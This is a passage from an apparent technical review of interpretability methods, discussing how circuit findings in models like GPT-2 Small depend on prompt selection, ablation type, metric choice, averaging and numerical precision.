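Under EAP-IG, circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers were consistent, with a task's circuit covering a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a single prompt. But they were hardly specific, because ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. Circuits made of individual neurons were less consistent but more specific, with a median coverage of 3.9% and an accuracy difference of 29.4 points. A second discovery method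 gave similar results, though the accuracy difference for heads and layers was somewhat larger (5.4 points).

One likely reason is that the circuits contain general-purpose components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit contains only attention heads, so these numbers don't apply to it directly. Still, anyone who calls a circuit "the IOI circuit" is also making a claim about inputs that are not IOI prompts, and should test some of those too.

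### Prompts the model gets wrong

Researchers often keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, as Franco and colleagues did when they traced their IOI circuits. This is reasonable for studying how the model succeeds, but the result may not explain its failures. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce both the model's successes and its failures. GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The researchers ran Wang and colleagues' circuit and circuits from three automated methods on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the prompts the model got right.

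With mean ablation, the circuits made the same choice as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 15.2% of the model's errors and gave the right answer on the rest. Its average faithfulness was still 0.956 because errors make up less than 1% of the prompts.

Much of the missing behaviour came from heads that the circuit leaves out or includes only at other positions. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add and chose 63 combinations of head and position. On fresh prompts, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75% of the model's errors, up from 14%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

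Some of these errors depended on which object was being given. For the 137 errors that only the enlarged circuit reproduced, the researchers replaced what the added heads had read from the object word with what they would have read from "snack". The circuit then switched to the right name in 107 cases. A description of the inputs that leaves out the list of objects would therefore omit something that can change the answer, even though the published algorithm gives the object no role.

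A circuit can reproduce a model's errors about as well as its correct answers. On a task about completing Python documentation, one circuit matched 69% of the model's errors and 66% of its correct answers. On some multiple-choice science questions, circuits reproduced errors less well, partly because the model tends to favor wrong answers only slightly, so a small change can reverse its choice. On IOI, circuits still reproduced errors less well when the researchers compared them with correct answers that the model favored just as slightly.

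They recommend reporting agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong, along with the number of prompts in each group. A team that has filtered out the errors can't do this, and should limit its claim to prompts the model gets right.

### What Certified Circuits guarantees

A dataset description can also come with a guarantee about small changes to the dataset. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) obtain one by running any discovery algorithm on many random subsamples, 1,000 in their experiments. Each run leaves out each example with probability p. The method certifies a component as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than a share τ. The remaining components are undecided and left out of the final circuit.

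The guarantee covers every dataset that differs from the original by at most r edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one example:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The paper's default settings for image models, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, give r = 1. Each example is left out of 60% of the runs, so replacing one can change a component's share of the runs by at most 0.4. A share above 0.95 therefore stays above 0.55, which is still a majority. Two edits could change the share by 0.64, which might not leave a majority. Covering more edits requires discarding more data in each run. At τ = 0.95, covering 59 edits, the largest radius the paper mentions, would require leaving out 99% of the examples.

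Anani and colleagues state that certified decisions stay the same for all the datasets within the radius, with 99.9% confidence. The formula supports a slightly weaker claim. It rules out a change from certified in to certified out, but a certified component can still become undecided. For example, suppose the algorithm selects a component whenever the subsample contains at least one of six particular prompts. The component's share is 1 − 0.6⁶ = 0.953, just enough for certification. Deleting one of those prompts lowers the share to 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.922, so the component becomes undecided and drops out of the circuit.

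The bound on edits is the important part for an input description. Up to r examples can be replaced with anything, including prompts from a new template, but rewriting the whole dataset in the passive voice would usually exceed that limit. The guarantee also concerns only which components the algorithm selects, so it doesn't rule out selecting the same wrong components every time.

On ordinary IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits reached 100% accuracy with 58% fewer connections than the standard method. On shifted prompts from a harder version of the task, the certified circuit answered 91% correctly, the standard one 85%, and the full model only 79%. The paper counts the gain over the standard circuit as an improvement, but on at least 12% of the prompts the certified circuit was right and the model was wrong. This is the kind of mismatch that Zhang and colleagues warn about.

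### A bad and a good description

Suppose a team wants to report that Wang and colleagues' circuit makes the same choices as GPT-2 Small. A bad description of the inputs would be:

> The circuit agrees with the model on a large and varied set of IOI prompts.

A reader can't tell from this whether the set includes DoubleIO prompts, both name orders or any of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues provide enough detail for a much better one:

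With mean ablation, the circuit gives the same name as the model on 99.5% of 10,000 prompts that the model gets right and 15.2% of 884 that it gets wrong. The prompts come from the 15 standard IOI templates, each in ABBA and BABA order, with random single-token names, places and objects. The 884 prompts are all the errors in a pool of 100,000, and the 10,000 are a sample of the correct answers from the same pool. There are no held-out templates and no separate results for the two name orders. The claim does not cover prompts that repeat the recipient's name, where the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does.

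## Stating what was removed and what replaced it

The phrase "with mean ablation" specifies only the kind of value that replaced the activations. Readers also need to know which activations the experimenter replaced, at which words, and which prompts went into the mean. Each of these details changes what a circuit has to do to score well, so a team that repeats the experiment with its own defaults may unknowingly test a different claim.

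### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues break an ablation down into six choices. They compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Common options | Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads, neurons or learned features | Attention heads |
| Node or edge | A component's whole output, or one connection between two components | Whole outputs |
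| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampling or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or different positions for different components | Each circuit head active only at its listed positions |
| Direction | Overwrite activations in a clean run, or restore them in a corrupted run | Overwrite in a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it (the complement) | The complement |

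Granularity sets the smallest part that counts as a component. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) counted how many components account for 90% of the net push towards a predicted word in a model built like GPT-2 Small. The median was 53 components when each of the 64 channels in an attention head counted separately, and 24 when a whole head counted as one.

Node ablation overwrites a component's whole output, so every later component reads the new value, whereas edge ablation changes what only one of them reads. Suppose a circuit consists of heads A, B and C, with A feeding B and B feeding C. Ablating every other node still lets A feed C directly, although the circuit has no such connection. Edge ablation removes that connection. One can also ablate whole paths from input to output, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers.

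What counts as success depends on the direction of patching and the set of components patched. If the experimenter starts from a clean run and overwrites everything outside the circuit, the behaviour should survive. If the experimenter starts from a corrupted run and copies in the circuit's clean activations, the behaviour should return. The second test is more lenient because clean information can travel from the circuit's components through connections outside the circuit. The first test blocks those connections if it is run on edges. The behaviour should be absent if the experimenter overwrites the circuit in a clean run, or restores everything except the circuit in a corrupted run.

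### How the IOI score moved

The IOI circuit scored 87% with the ablation method Wang and colleagues chose. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other methods. Ablating edges instead of whole outputs gave substantially higher scores. Resampling from three-name prompts gave lower scores than using the mean, although for edges the difference could have been due to chance. Ablating at every token position, regardless of which positions the circuit specifies, consistently lowered the score.

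The published circuit specifies both connections and positions, so ablating edges at specific positions tests it most directly. That test gave a median score well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the ablation has probably removed something that normally weakens that preference. This result gives a researcher reason to look for missing parts, whereas a score of 87% might suggest that the circuit was nearly complete. Miller and colleagues think that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit, and therefore a different algorithm, if they had used a different test.

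The score was higher for prompts in the BABA name order than for those in the ABBA order, and it rose steadily with the number of three-name prompts used to compute the mean.

Scores varied widely between prompts even when the method stayed the same. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this high because the calculation divides by the full model's logit difference. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the circuit scores 30,000%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, which keeps such prompts from dominating the result but also hides them. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

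They found similar problems in a circuit for the Docstring task, in which a small attention-only model completes the argument list in a Python function's documentation. Under edge ablation, the circuit scored much better with mean values than with resampled ones. Its discoverers had resampled whole outputs, and they might have trusted the circuit much less if they had resampled edges instead.

### What zero, mean and resampling leave behind

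Part of a component's output usually stays the same from prompt to prompt, and part of it changes. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write this as

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

A component's output on prompt x is a(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is its average output over a set of reference prompts and δ(x) is the part particular to x. Zero ablation replaces a(x) with 0, which removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces it with μ, which removes only δ(x). Resampling replaces it with μ + δ(x′), where x′ is another prompt, so it removes δ(x) and adds δ(x′).

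Imagine a head whose output consists of two numbers. The first shows how strongly the head signals that a name comes next, and the second is positive for Mary and negative for John. On IOI prompts the head writes (4, 2) when the answer is Mary and (4, −2) when it is John. If both answers are equally common, the mean is (4, 0). On a Mary prompt, the three ablations then do the following:

- Zero writes (0, 0), so the model loses the signal that a name is due as well as the name.
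- The mean writes (4, 0), so the model still expects a name but gets no help from this head in choosing one.
- Resampling from a John prompt writes (4, −2), so the head now argues for the wrong name.

The reference prompts determine what counts as constant. A name seldom comes next in ordinary text, so this head's average over such text might be close to (0, 0), and mean ablation would then do almost the same as zero ablation. "Mean ablation" therefore describes an experiment only if the researchers also say what they averaged over.

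The number of prompts in the mean also matters. An average over n prompts equals μ plus the average of n leftover δ's. If the prompts are independent, the typical size of that leftover shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Resampling is the case n = 1. Wang and colleagues used about seven prompts per template, which leaves roughly 38% as much foreign information as a single prompt would. If this leftover interferes with the answer, averaging over more prompts should give higher scores and resampling should give the lowest, as Miller and colleagues observed.

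The choice of donor prompt (the prompt that supplies the resampled activations) can determine the result by itself. In the Sports Players task, a model has to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the entire model, it was right about a third of the time, which is chance level. When they resampled the entire model, it was right 0% of the time, because the donor prompt was always about an athlete from a different sport. The published circuit also scored 0% under resampling. This shows how much harder the test becomes when every replaced component pushes the model toward a wrong answer. It doesn't refute the original work, which only aimed to find where the model recalls the sport. The three-name donor prompts used for IOI bias the model less toward a wrong answer, since their names are unrelated to the two candidates.

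Some studies add random noise to the representations of the input words instead. Noise and zeros can both push activations far from anything the model normally produces. Means and resampled values stay closer to its usual range, although the mean may not be a value the model produces on any single prompt.

### A connection that matters only under zero ablation

The effect of the replacement value is easy to follow character by character in X-Proportion, the tiny transformer whose answer key depended on a replacement value that was not stated. Given y, x, z, x, w, the model should output the fraction of characters so far that are x: 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5.

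An MLP layer marks the x's, and an attention head averages those marks over the characters so far. The disputed connection runs straight from the input to this head. It carries both the character and its position, but the head uses only the position.

Ablating that connection by resampling from the string z, w, w, y, x makes it carry "y, position 4" instead of "x, position 4" at the fourth place. The position is unchanged, so the output is still 1/2. Ablating with zeros removes the position as well as the character, so the head can no longer identify which characters came earlier.

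Mean ablation works like resampling if the researchers average each position separately, because "position 4" is the same in every string. If they average over all positions together, the connection carries the same value everywhere and the head loses the position information, as it does with zero ablation. Two experiments using "mean ablation" could therefore give different results about whether this connection belongs to the circuit.

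Neither answer is a mistake. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit until researchers also specify the ablation and the metric. Researchers have to decide whether working out positions is part of the X-Proportion task, and whether the IOI circuit should include whatever causes the model to output a name.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

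A score that depends on the replacement value could still be useful for comparing circuits if better circuits always ranked above worse ones. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do.

They began with published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models. Besides IOI and Docstring, these were Greater-Than, where the model completes a year so that a period ends later than it began, and Acronym, where it predicts the letters of an acronym. They made rival circuits of the same size by replacing some of each published circuit's connections with an equal number from outside it. For Acronym, they exchanged whole heads instead. The edits ranged from a single exchange to 75% of the circuit. Equal size matters because a smaller circuit might do worse just because it has fewer parts.

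Every circuit S received two scores. F_a(S) is its faithfulness under replacement value a, measured by how close its output probabilities are to the full model's. Q(S) measures its behaviour on new prompts. For most tasks, Q is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the model, including the model's mistakes. For Greater-Than, it is the share of valid years. In each pair, the better circuit B is the one with the higher Q, and the other is W. Faithfulness misranks the pair if

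Q(B) > Q(W) but F_a(W) > F_a(B).

For example, if B gives the model's answer on 95% of new prompts and W on 80%, the pair is misranked when W has the higher faithfulness. Choosing by faithfulness would then lower agreement with the model on new prompts by 15 percentage points. The table gives the share of misranked pairs, with ties counted as not misranked.

| Task and pair | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
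|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, published circuit and a rival | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| IOI, two rivals | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than, published circuit and a rival | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| Greater-Than, two rivals | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring, published circuit and a rival | 8.7% | 14.0% | 29.3% |
| Docstring, two rivals | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym, published circuit and a rival | 5.8% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
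| Acronym, two rivals | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, zero ablation ranked pairs of circuits less accurately than chance. When it misranked two circuits, the one it favoured gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often on average. The Greater-Than results could lead a team to use mean ablation instead, but mean ablation was the worst choice for the published IOI circuit. When it misranked two circuits there, the one it favoured agreed with the model 6.6 points less often. The IOI prompts all came from one template in the ABBA order, so these rates may not hold for other templates.

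Geng and colleagues also used ten small models built to contain a known circuit. In one of them, replacing removed components with zeros gave the wrong result in 71.7% of comparisons with the true circuit, and the favoured circuit agreed with the model 61 points less often on average. Across all fourteen tasks, resampling misranked some pairs of rival circuits under all three faithfulness metrics: 3.7% when comparing whole probability distributions, 6.1% when using the logit difference, and 5.2% when using a difference in probabilities.

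Circuits from automated discovery methods had the same problem. The researchers ran four methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG, 30 times per task and compared the circuits each method found. On the four language-model tasks, faithfulness under resampling misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. For EAP-IG, the rate rose from 24.4% to 46.2% when the mean was used instead of resampling. Choosing the wrong circuit lost only about 1.5 points on average there, so many of these circuits were almost equally good.

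These results are biased towards resampling because Q itself uses it. To measure a circuit's behaviour on new prompts, the researchers had to replace everything outside the circuit, and they always did so by resampling. Faithfulness scores that also use resampling are therefore compared with a measure computed in much the same way. If the researchers had used zeros in Q, the zero column might have looked better. The table is good evidence that the ranking of the same circuits changes with the replacement value, but weak evidence that resampling is the right choice.

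Q is also a better guide for some tasks than for others. Under Q, the published IOI circuit agrees with the model 99% of the time, but the Docstring circuit agrees only 34% of the time. The low figure is consistent with Miller and colleagues' finding that the Docstring circuit does poorly when edges are resampled. It also makes "better" and "worse" less meaningful for that task.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking of circuits to what they call context distortion. A circuit takes input from the rest of the model, so replacing values outside the circuit changes its inputs. A circuit can then score well because it works well with the replacement values, even if it reproduces the model's ordinary behaviour less well than a lower-scoring circuit.

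To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the gap in Q was at least half a percentage point and the misranking also appeared on new prompts. They left both circuits unchanged and restored some of the connections outside them to the activations that the intact model produces on the same prompt. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair and counted a reversal only if the same set also corrected the ranking on new prompts. This succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resampling had misranked. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

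This is strong evidence that the surrounding activations contribute to the wrong rankings, but weaker evidence that they explain misranking in general, because the researchers chose persistent cases and searched for a restoration that worked. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoration makes a right ranking wrong. Geng and colleagues offer restoration only as a diagnosis, because the restored activations may supply information that the circuit could not compute.

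### Removing a few parts or keeping only a few

The replacement value matters much more in some experiments than in others. Oskin took the components that contribute most to each prediction and replaced them, then did the reverse by keeping them and replacing all the others:

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the circuit: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only the circuit: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

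Removing the circuit gives nearly the same result with all three replacement values, because each one eliminates a large contribution and leaves the rest of the model running on its own activations. Keeping only the circuit means replacing nearly all of the model's 46,080 components, so the replacement values' effects on the answer add up.

Zero ablation removes most of the push away from the predicted word, which makes the circuit look better for a reason unrelated to the circuit. In this model, the components that push away from the predicted word have a combined effect about 20 times as large as the net push towards it, so removing most of that effect can raise the word's logit above its value in the intact model. In a related test, 12% of predictions survived even when Oskin zeroed every attention channel and MLP neuron at the position in question. Some of the 33% may therefore not depend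 on the circuit.

Oskin also searched for the smallest set of components that could produce a prediction by itself. The median set had 16 components when all other components were set to zero, and 18 when a fixed linear map supplied what each layer would typically add. The similar sizes do not show that a set found with one replacement would work with the other, because each search looked only for a set that worked with its own replacement.

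Faithfulness is measured by keeping a few components and removing the rest, which helps explain why it is so sensitive to what replaces them. Results are often steadier when only a few components are removed. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, out of 1,024, that the model needs for mathematics. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems, by 40.6 points, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3. On simple arithmetic, accuracy fell by 60.2 points with zeroing and 55.4 with mean ablation. The differences between the two methods are within the variation between runs, and general language ability fell by 1 point with either method.

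The two ablations may agree on the mathematics heads because of what those heads appear to do. Bair and colleagues cite earlier work in which two of these heads attend to the first and second numbers in a sum. Those numbers differ from prompt to prompt, so the heads contribute mostly δ(x), which both ablations remove. The ablations may not agree for the "universal heads" that Bair and colleagues found in the first layers of several models. Zeroing one of these in Llama-3.1-8B made the model repeat sentences and damaged many tasks, which could happen if later layers depend on a constant signal from it. Bair and colleagues compared zeroing with mean ablation only for the mathematics heads.

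Zero and mean ablation can also agree because the mean is close to zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) located the 1% of units that respond most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena, including agreement between subject and verb. They ablated those units in seven models and measured how much worse the models became at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Across the phenomena, the effects of zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or more in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT2-XL. In those five models, the means were about 0.0001 or less, so both ablations set the units to almost the same value. GPT2-XL's means were often well away from zero.

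The high correlations do not show that replacing each unit with its own mean would have given the same result. As the paper describes it, the mean was taken over all units in all layers, so positive and negative units can cancel out. For example, if one unit is always at 5 and another is always at −5, their joint mean is 0, though neither is ever near 0.

The comparison with random units also changed. Under zero ablation, the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average and random units by 1.68%. Under mean ablation, the figures were 7.88% and 5.82%. The effect of the selected units barely changed, so checking them alone would have missed the loss of most of their advantage over random units. The change probably comes from Gemma and GPT2-XL, since the replacement value was close to zero in the other models.

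Park and colleagues studied which attention heads matter when a model solves competition mathematics. The mean was hard to define because solutions differ in length, content and stage of reasoning, which leaves no template to average over. In a pilot, they mean-ablated five heads linked to reasoning and, separately, five heads from the original model's circuit. Each ablation lowered accuracy from about 60 to about 50. Because mean ablation barely distinguished the two groups, they used zero ablation for the main experiments and interpreted a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

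That is a reasonable claim for the method, but using zeros also causes a problem here. When Park and colleagues zeroed a third group of heads, taken from circuits for trivia questions, the smaller of two distilled models scored 0 on all four reasoning benchmarks. We can't tell from such a collapse whether the heads supplied information about the problem or a constant signal that the rest of the model relies on. Switching to another replacement value because the first one failed to separate the groups is also risky, since the choice then depends on the result. Park and colleagues reported their pilot, so readers can take that into account.

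### Choosing and reporting the replacement

The replacement value should preserve the information that the claim assumes and remove the information that the claim is meant to explain. A claim about how GPT-2 Small chooses Mary over John assumes that a name comes next. A mean over three-name prompts, taken separately at each position, preserves that information. A claim about how the model predicts that a name comes next requires zeros, or a mean over text in which names are not expected. Resampling suits a claim about how the model responds to a difference between two kinds of prompt, provided that the donor prompt differs from the original only in that respect. If no comparable prompts exist, zero may be the only practical option, and the claim should then be about complete removal.

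The ablation should match the circuit's description. A description that lists connections needs edge ablation rather than node ablation, and one that lists token positions needs ablation by position.

Researchers should report all six choices, which prompts they used to compute the replacement value, how many prompts they used, and whether they averaged separately at each position. They should also repeat the test with at least one other replacement value on the same circuit and prompts, and run any control, such as random components, with each value. This is most important when the test keeps only the circuit or compares rival circuits. If the ranking changes, researchers who say that one circuit is better must name the replacement value for which that is true.

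For Wang and colleagues' headline score, such a report could read:

The circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 Small's average logit difference on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. The test starts from a clean run and leaves the MLP layers intact. It replaces the whole output of every attention head outside the circuit, and of the circuit's own heads outside their listed positions, with that head's mean output at the same position over about seven three-name prompts per template. Resampling outputs from three-name prompts instead of averaging them lowers the score. Ablating connections instead of whole outputs raises it, with a median above 100% at the listed positions.

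## Stating the metric, the averaging and the sampling error

The 87% figure for the IOI circuit also depends on how the experimenters scored each prompt, how they averaged the scores, and how many prompts they used. A different metric or average can change the conclusion even if every activation stays the same. The number of prompts determines how much chance could have affected the result.

### Four metrics and what each can miss

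Logit difference compares two words, the right answer and one wrong answer. Probability is the share the model assigns to the right answer, in competition with every other word. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the model's probabilities P for all words with the probabilities Q after an intervention:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)], summed over all words w

It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Answer agreement is the share of prompts on which the model gives the same answer before and after.

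Imagine a model that can output only "Mary", "John" or "the", with logits of 4, 1 and 2. Two different ablations could change the metrics as follows:

| Ablation | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | KL | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 84% | 0 | Mary |
| Lowers both names' logits by 3 | 3 | 27% | 0.81 | the |
| Raises John's logit by 2.9 | 0.1 | 49% | 0.42 | Mary |

The first ablation stops the model from naming anyone, but the logit difference stays at 3. The second removes nearly all of the model's preference for Mary over John, but the top word stays the same, so answer agreement would show no effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a study of patching on IOI, argues that logit difference is a better measure of a patch's success than the share of answers the patch flips.

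KL divergence detects both ablations, but it doesn't show whether a change made the right answer more or less likely. It also counts changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the task.

Researchers also have to decide whether a circuit should favour the right answer as strongly as possible or only as strongly as the full model does. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, has a separate metric for each goal. The first is higher the more strongly the circuit favours the right answer. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the second is best at 0, when the circuit's logit difference between the right and wrong answers equals the full model's. A circuit that recovers 150% of the full model's logit difference therefore does well on the first metric and badly on the second.

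### Zhang and Nanda's comparison

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the first systematic comparison of these choices for patching. They copied clean activations into corrupted runs and measured the effect with probability, logit difference and, in some experiments, KL divergence. They also compared two ways to corrupt a prompt. One adds random noise to the model's representation of the key words. The other replaces those words with similar ones, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in".

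Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, five neighbouring layers at a time, on 145 pairs of factual prompts like these. Meng and colleagues had earlier used noise and found the effect concentrated in the early-middle layers, at the last token of the subject ("The Eiffel Tower"). Zhang and Nanda saw a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it was barely visible with replaced words. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

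The metric also changed which token seemed most important. The table shows the total effect at the subject's last token divided by the total effect at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last token had the larger effect under probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect under logit difference.

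Zhang and Nanda studied the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 Small. They corrupted the second "John", patched one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Every detected head belonged to the published circuit, but which heads they detected depended on the method. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing words, they detected both Negative Name Mover Heads using logit difference or KL divergence, but only one using probability.

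Probability missed the other head because it can't fall below zero. In the corrupted run, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. A head had to lower it by 0.027 to be detected, and the missed head lowered it by only 0.022. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability dropped to 0.0005. Probability could then detect neither head, but logit difference could still detect them.

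The Name Mover Heads normally put 58% of their attention on the recipient's name, but with noise they put 26% on the recipient's name and 21% on the giver's. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads then recovered about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it when words had been replaced instead. The researchers took this as tentative evidence that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training, where its usual mechanisms break down.

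The results also depended on which words they corrupted. They missed most of the Name Mover Heads when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every method found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing words where possible and using logit difference rather than probability, though they also considered KL a reasonable choice for finding circuits. They argued that a head that raises the logits of all names equally should not count as part of the IOI circuit, and logit difference excludes it. Excluding such a head is right for a claim about how the model chooses between two names, but wrong for a claim about how it comes to output a name at all, as the first ablation in the three-word example shows.

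### What later work found about metrics

Heimersheim and Nanda think the metric matters most in exploratory work. When researchers test whether they have found the circuit, all the metrics should agree, and agreement is stronger evidence than any one metric. If the metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most.

Some later comparisons found that the metric made little difference. *Weight Patching* (2026) mapped the important components in Llama-3.1-8B twice, once using KL and once using similarity to an internal vector. The two maps looked nearly identical, though this was a visual comparison on one task. Wu and colleagues reached qualitatively the same conclusions with KL as with differences in logits or probabilities. But they couldn't use KL on Pythia-160M, because some words' probabilities were rounded to zero, which made the KL infinite.

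In the digit-classifying network that Asiaee tested, the choice of metric mattered only under severe interventions. When each unit had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, three metrics gave statistically indistinguishable results. At a 50% chance, the reduced network scored 0.674 for agreement with the original and 0.578 on a KL-based metric, a larger difference than sampling error could explain. Agreement between metrics under mild interventions is therefore not enough to assume that they will agree under stronger ones.

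Rounding can also distort small KL values, which can affect circuit discovery. Algorithms such as ACDC score each connection by the KL between the model's normal output and its output without that connection. Most connections hardly matter, so most scores are tiny, and standard software calculates them by adding and subtracting much larger numbers. In one example, the formula requires 1.000000005 − 1, but at default precision the computer stores the first number as 1 and returns a KL of 0.

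In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in PyTorch. They rescored connections using Miller and colleagues' circuit-discovery code, and counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%. At default precision, 19% of the scores were wrong for IOI in GPT-2 Small, 46% for Greater-Than in the same model, and 59% for IOI in GPT-2 Medium.

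The errors were in scores below about 0.000001, and the 1,000 highest-scoring connections stayed the same. A circuit that keeps only strong connections should therefore be unaffected, but one with a very low threshold may include or exclude connections because of rounding. Half precision, which saves memory, was much less reliable, and only 38% of the top 1,000 connections in GPT-2 Medium were correct. Computing KL directly from the logits, with a formula that avoids the subtraction, removed nearly all the errors at both precisions. Researchers who use KL should report the numerical precision and the formula, and should not simply set negative scores to zero, because this hides the error without correcting it.

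### Ratio of means or mean of ratios

Once each prompt has a score, there is more than one way to average. Suppose a test has two prompts:

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Mean | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

The ratio of means is 2 / 2.25 = 89%, and the mean of ratios is 137.5%. One team could report that the circuit recovers most of the behaviour, and another could report from the same four numbers that it exceeds the full model by more than a third.

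The ratio of means gives more weight to prompts on which the full model strongly prefers the right answer, so here the first prompt counts eight times as much as the second. The mean of ratios gives every prompt the same weight, so a few extreme ratios can dominate it. The two averages estimate different quantities, so a report has to state which one it uses.

Miller and colleagues calculated the IOI circuit's score as both a mean of ratios and a ratio of means. The mean of ratios was substantially higher than the ratio of means, which Wang and colleagues had used.

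The mean of ratios also fails on prompts that the model gets wrong. If the full model's logit difference is −0.5 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit gets the right answer but scores −200%. A circuit with a difference of −1 favors the wrong answer more strongly than the model does but scores 200%.

Clipping each ratio, as Asiaee does, turns the 200% in the example into 100% and gives a mean of 87.5%. That mean is close to the ratio of means only by coincidence, and the clipping hides the circuit's overshoot. Asiaee's recovery scores of 96% and 97% on IOI would therefore not be comparable with Wang and colleagues' 87% even if the interventions were the same.

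An overshoot on one prompt can cancel a shortfall on another in both the 89% and the 137.5%. To measure how closely the circuit follows the model on individual prompts, a team can instead average the absolute gaps between their logit differences. The gaps here are 1 and 0.5, so their mean is 0.75, while the two average logit differences are only 0.25 apart.

### When two models "share a circuit"

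Researchers also use scores to compare circuits, for example to claim that two models solve a task in the same way. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested how much such a claim depends on the method of comparison. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, including a dense model and one whose training forced 75% of the weights to be zero. They extracted circuits from both and measured the Jaccard overlap between the ten top-ranked items in each.

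| Items compared | Proofs both models got right | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, ties broken by list order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Random groups of connections, weighted by score | 0.155 | 0.137 |

The overlap in the first row is an artefact of how the program chose the heads, so it is not evidence that the models largely share a circuit. The program ranked each head by the number of selected connections that passed through it, and many heads tied. It broke ties by taking the heads that came first in its list, which had the same order for both models. For example, if the same 100 heads tie for ten places in both models, this rule selects the same ten each time, an overlap of 1. Choosing ten independently at random for each model would give an overlap of about 0.05.

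Sheng and Fu compared the observed overlap of 0.666 with that of random sets drawn from the 31 heads that had made at least one top-ten list. The random sets had an average overlap of 0.199, and the difference was significant (p < 0.001). The test ruled out only random selection from those 31 heads, so it could not show whether the models or the tie-breaking rule had caused the agreement. In another pair of models, Sheng and Fu ranked all 1,024 heads by the measured effect of ablating each one, and the overlap was 0.006, about what chance would give.

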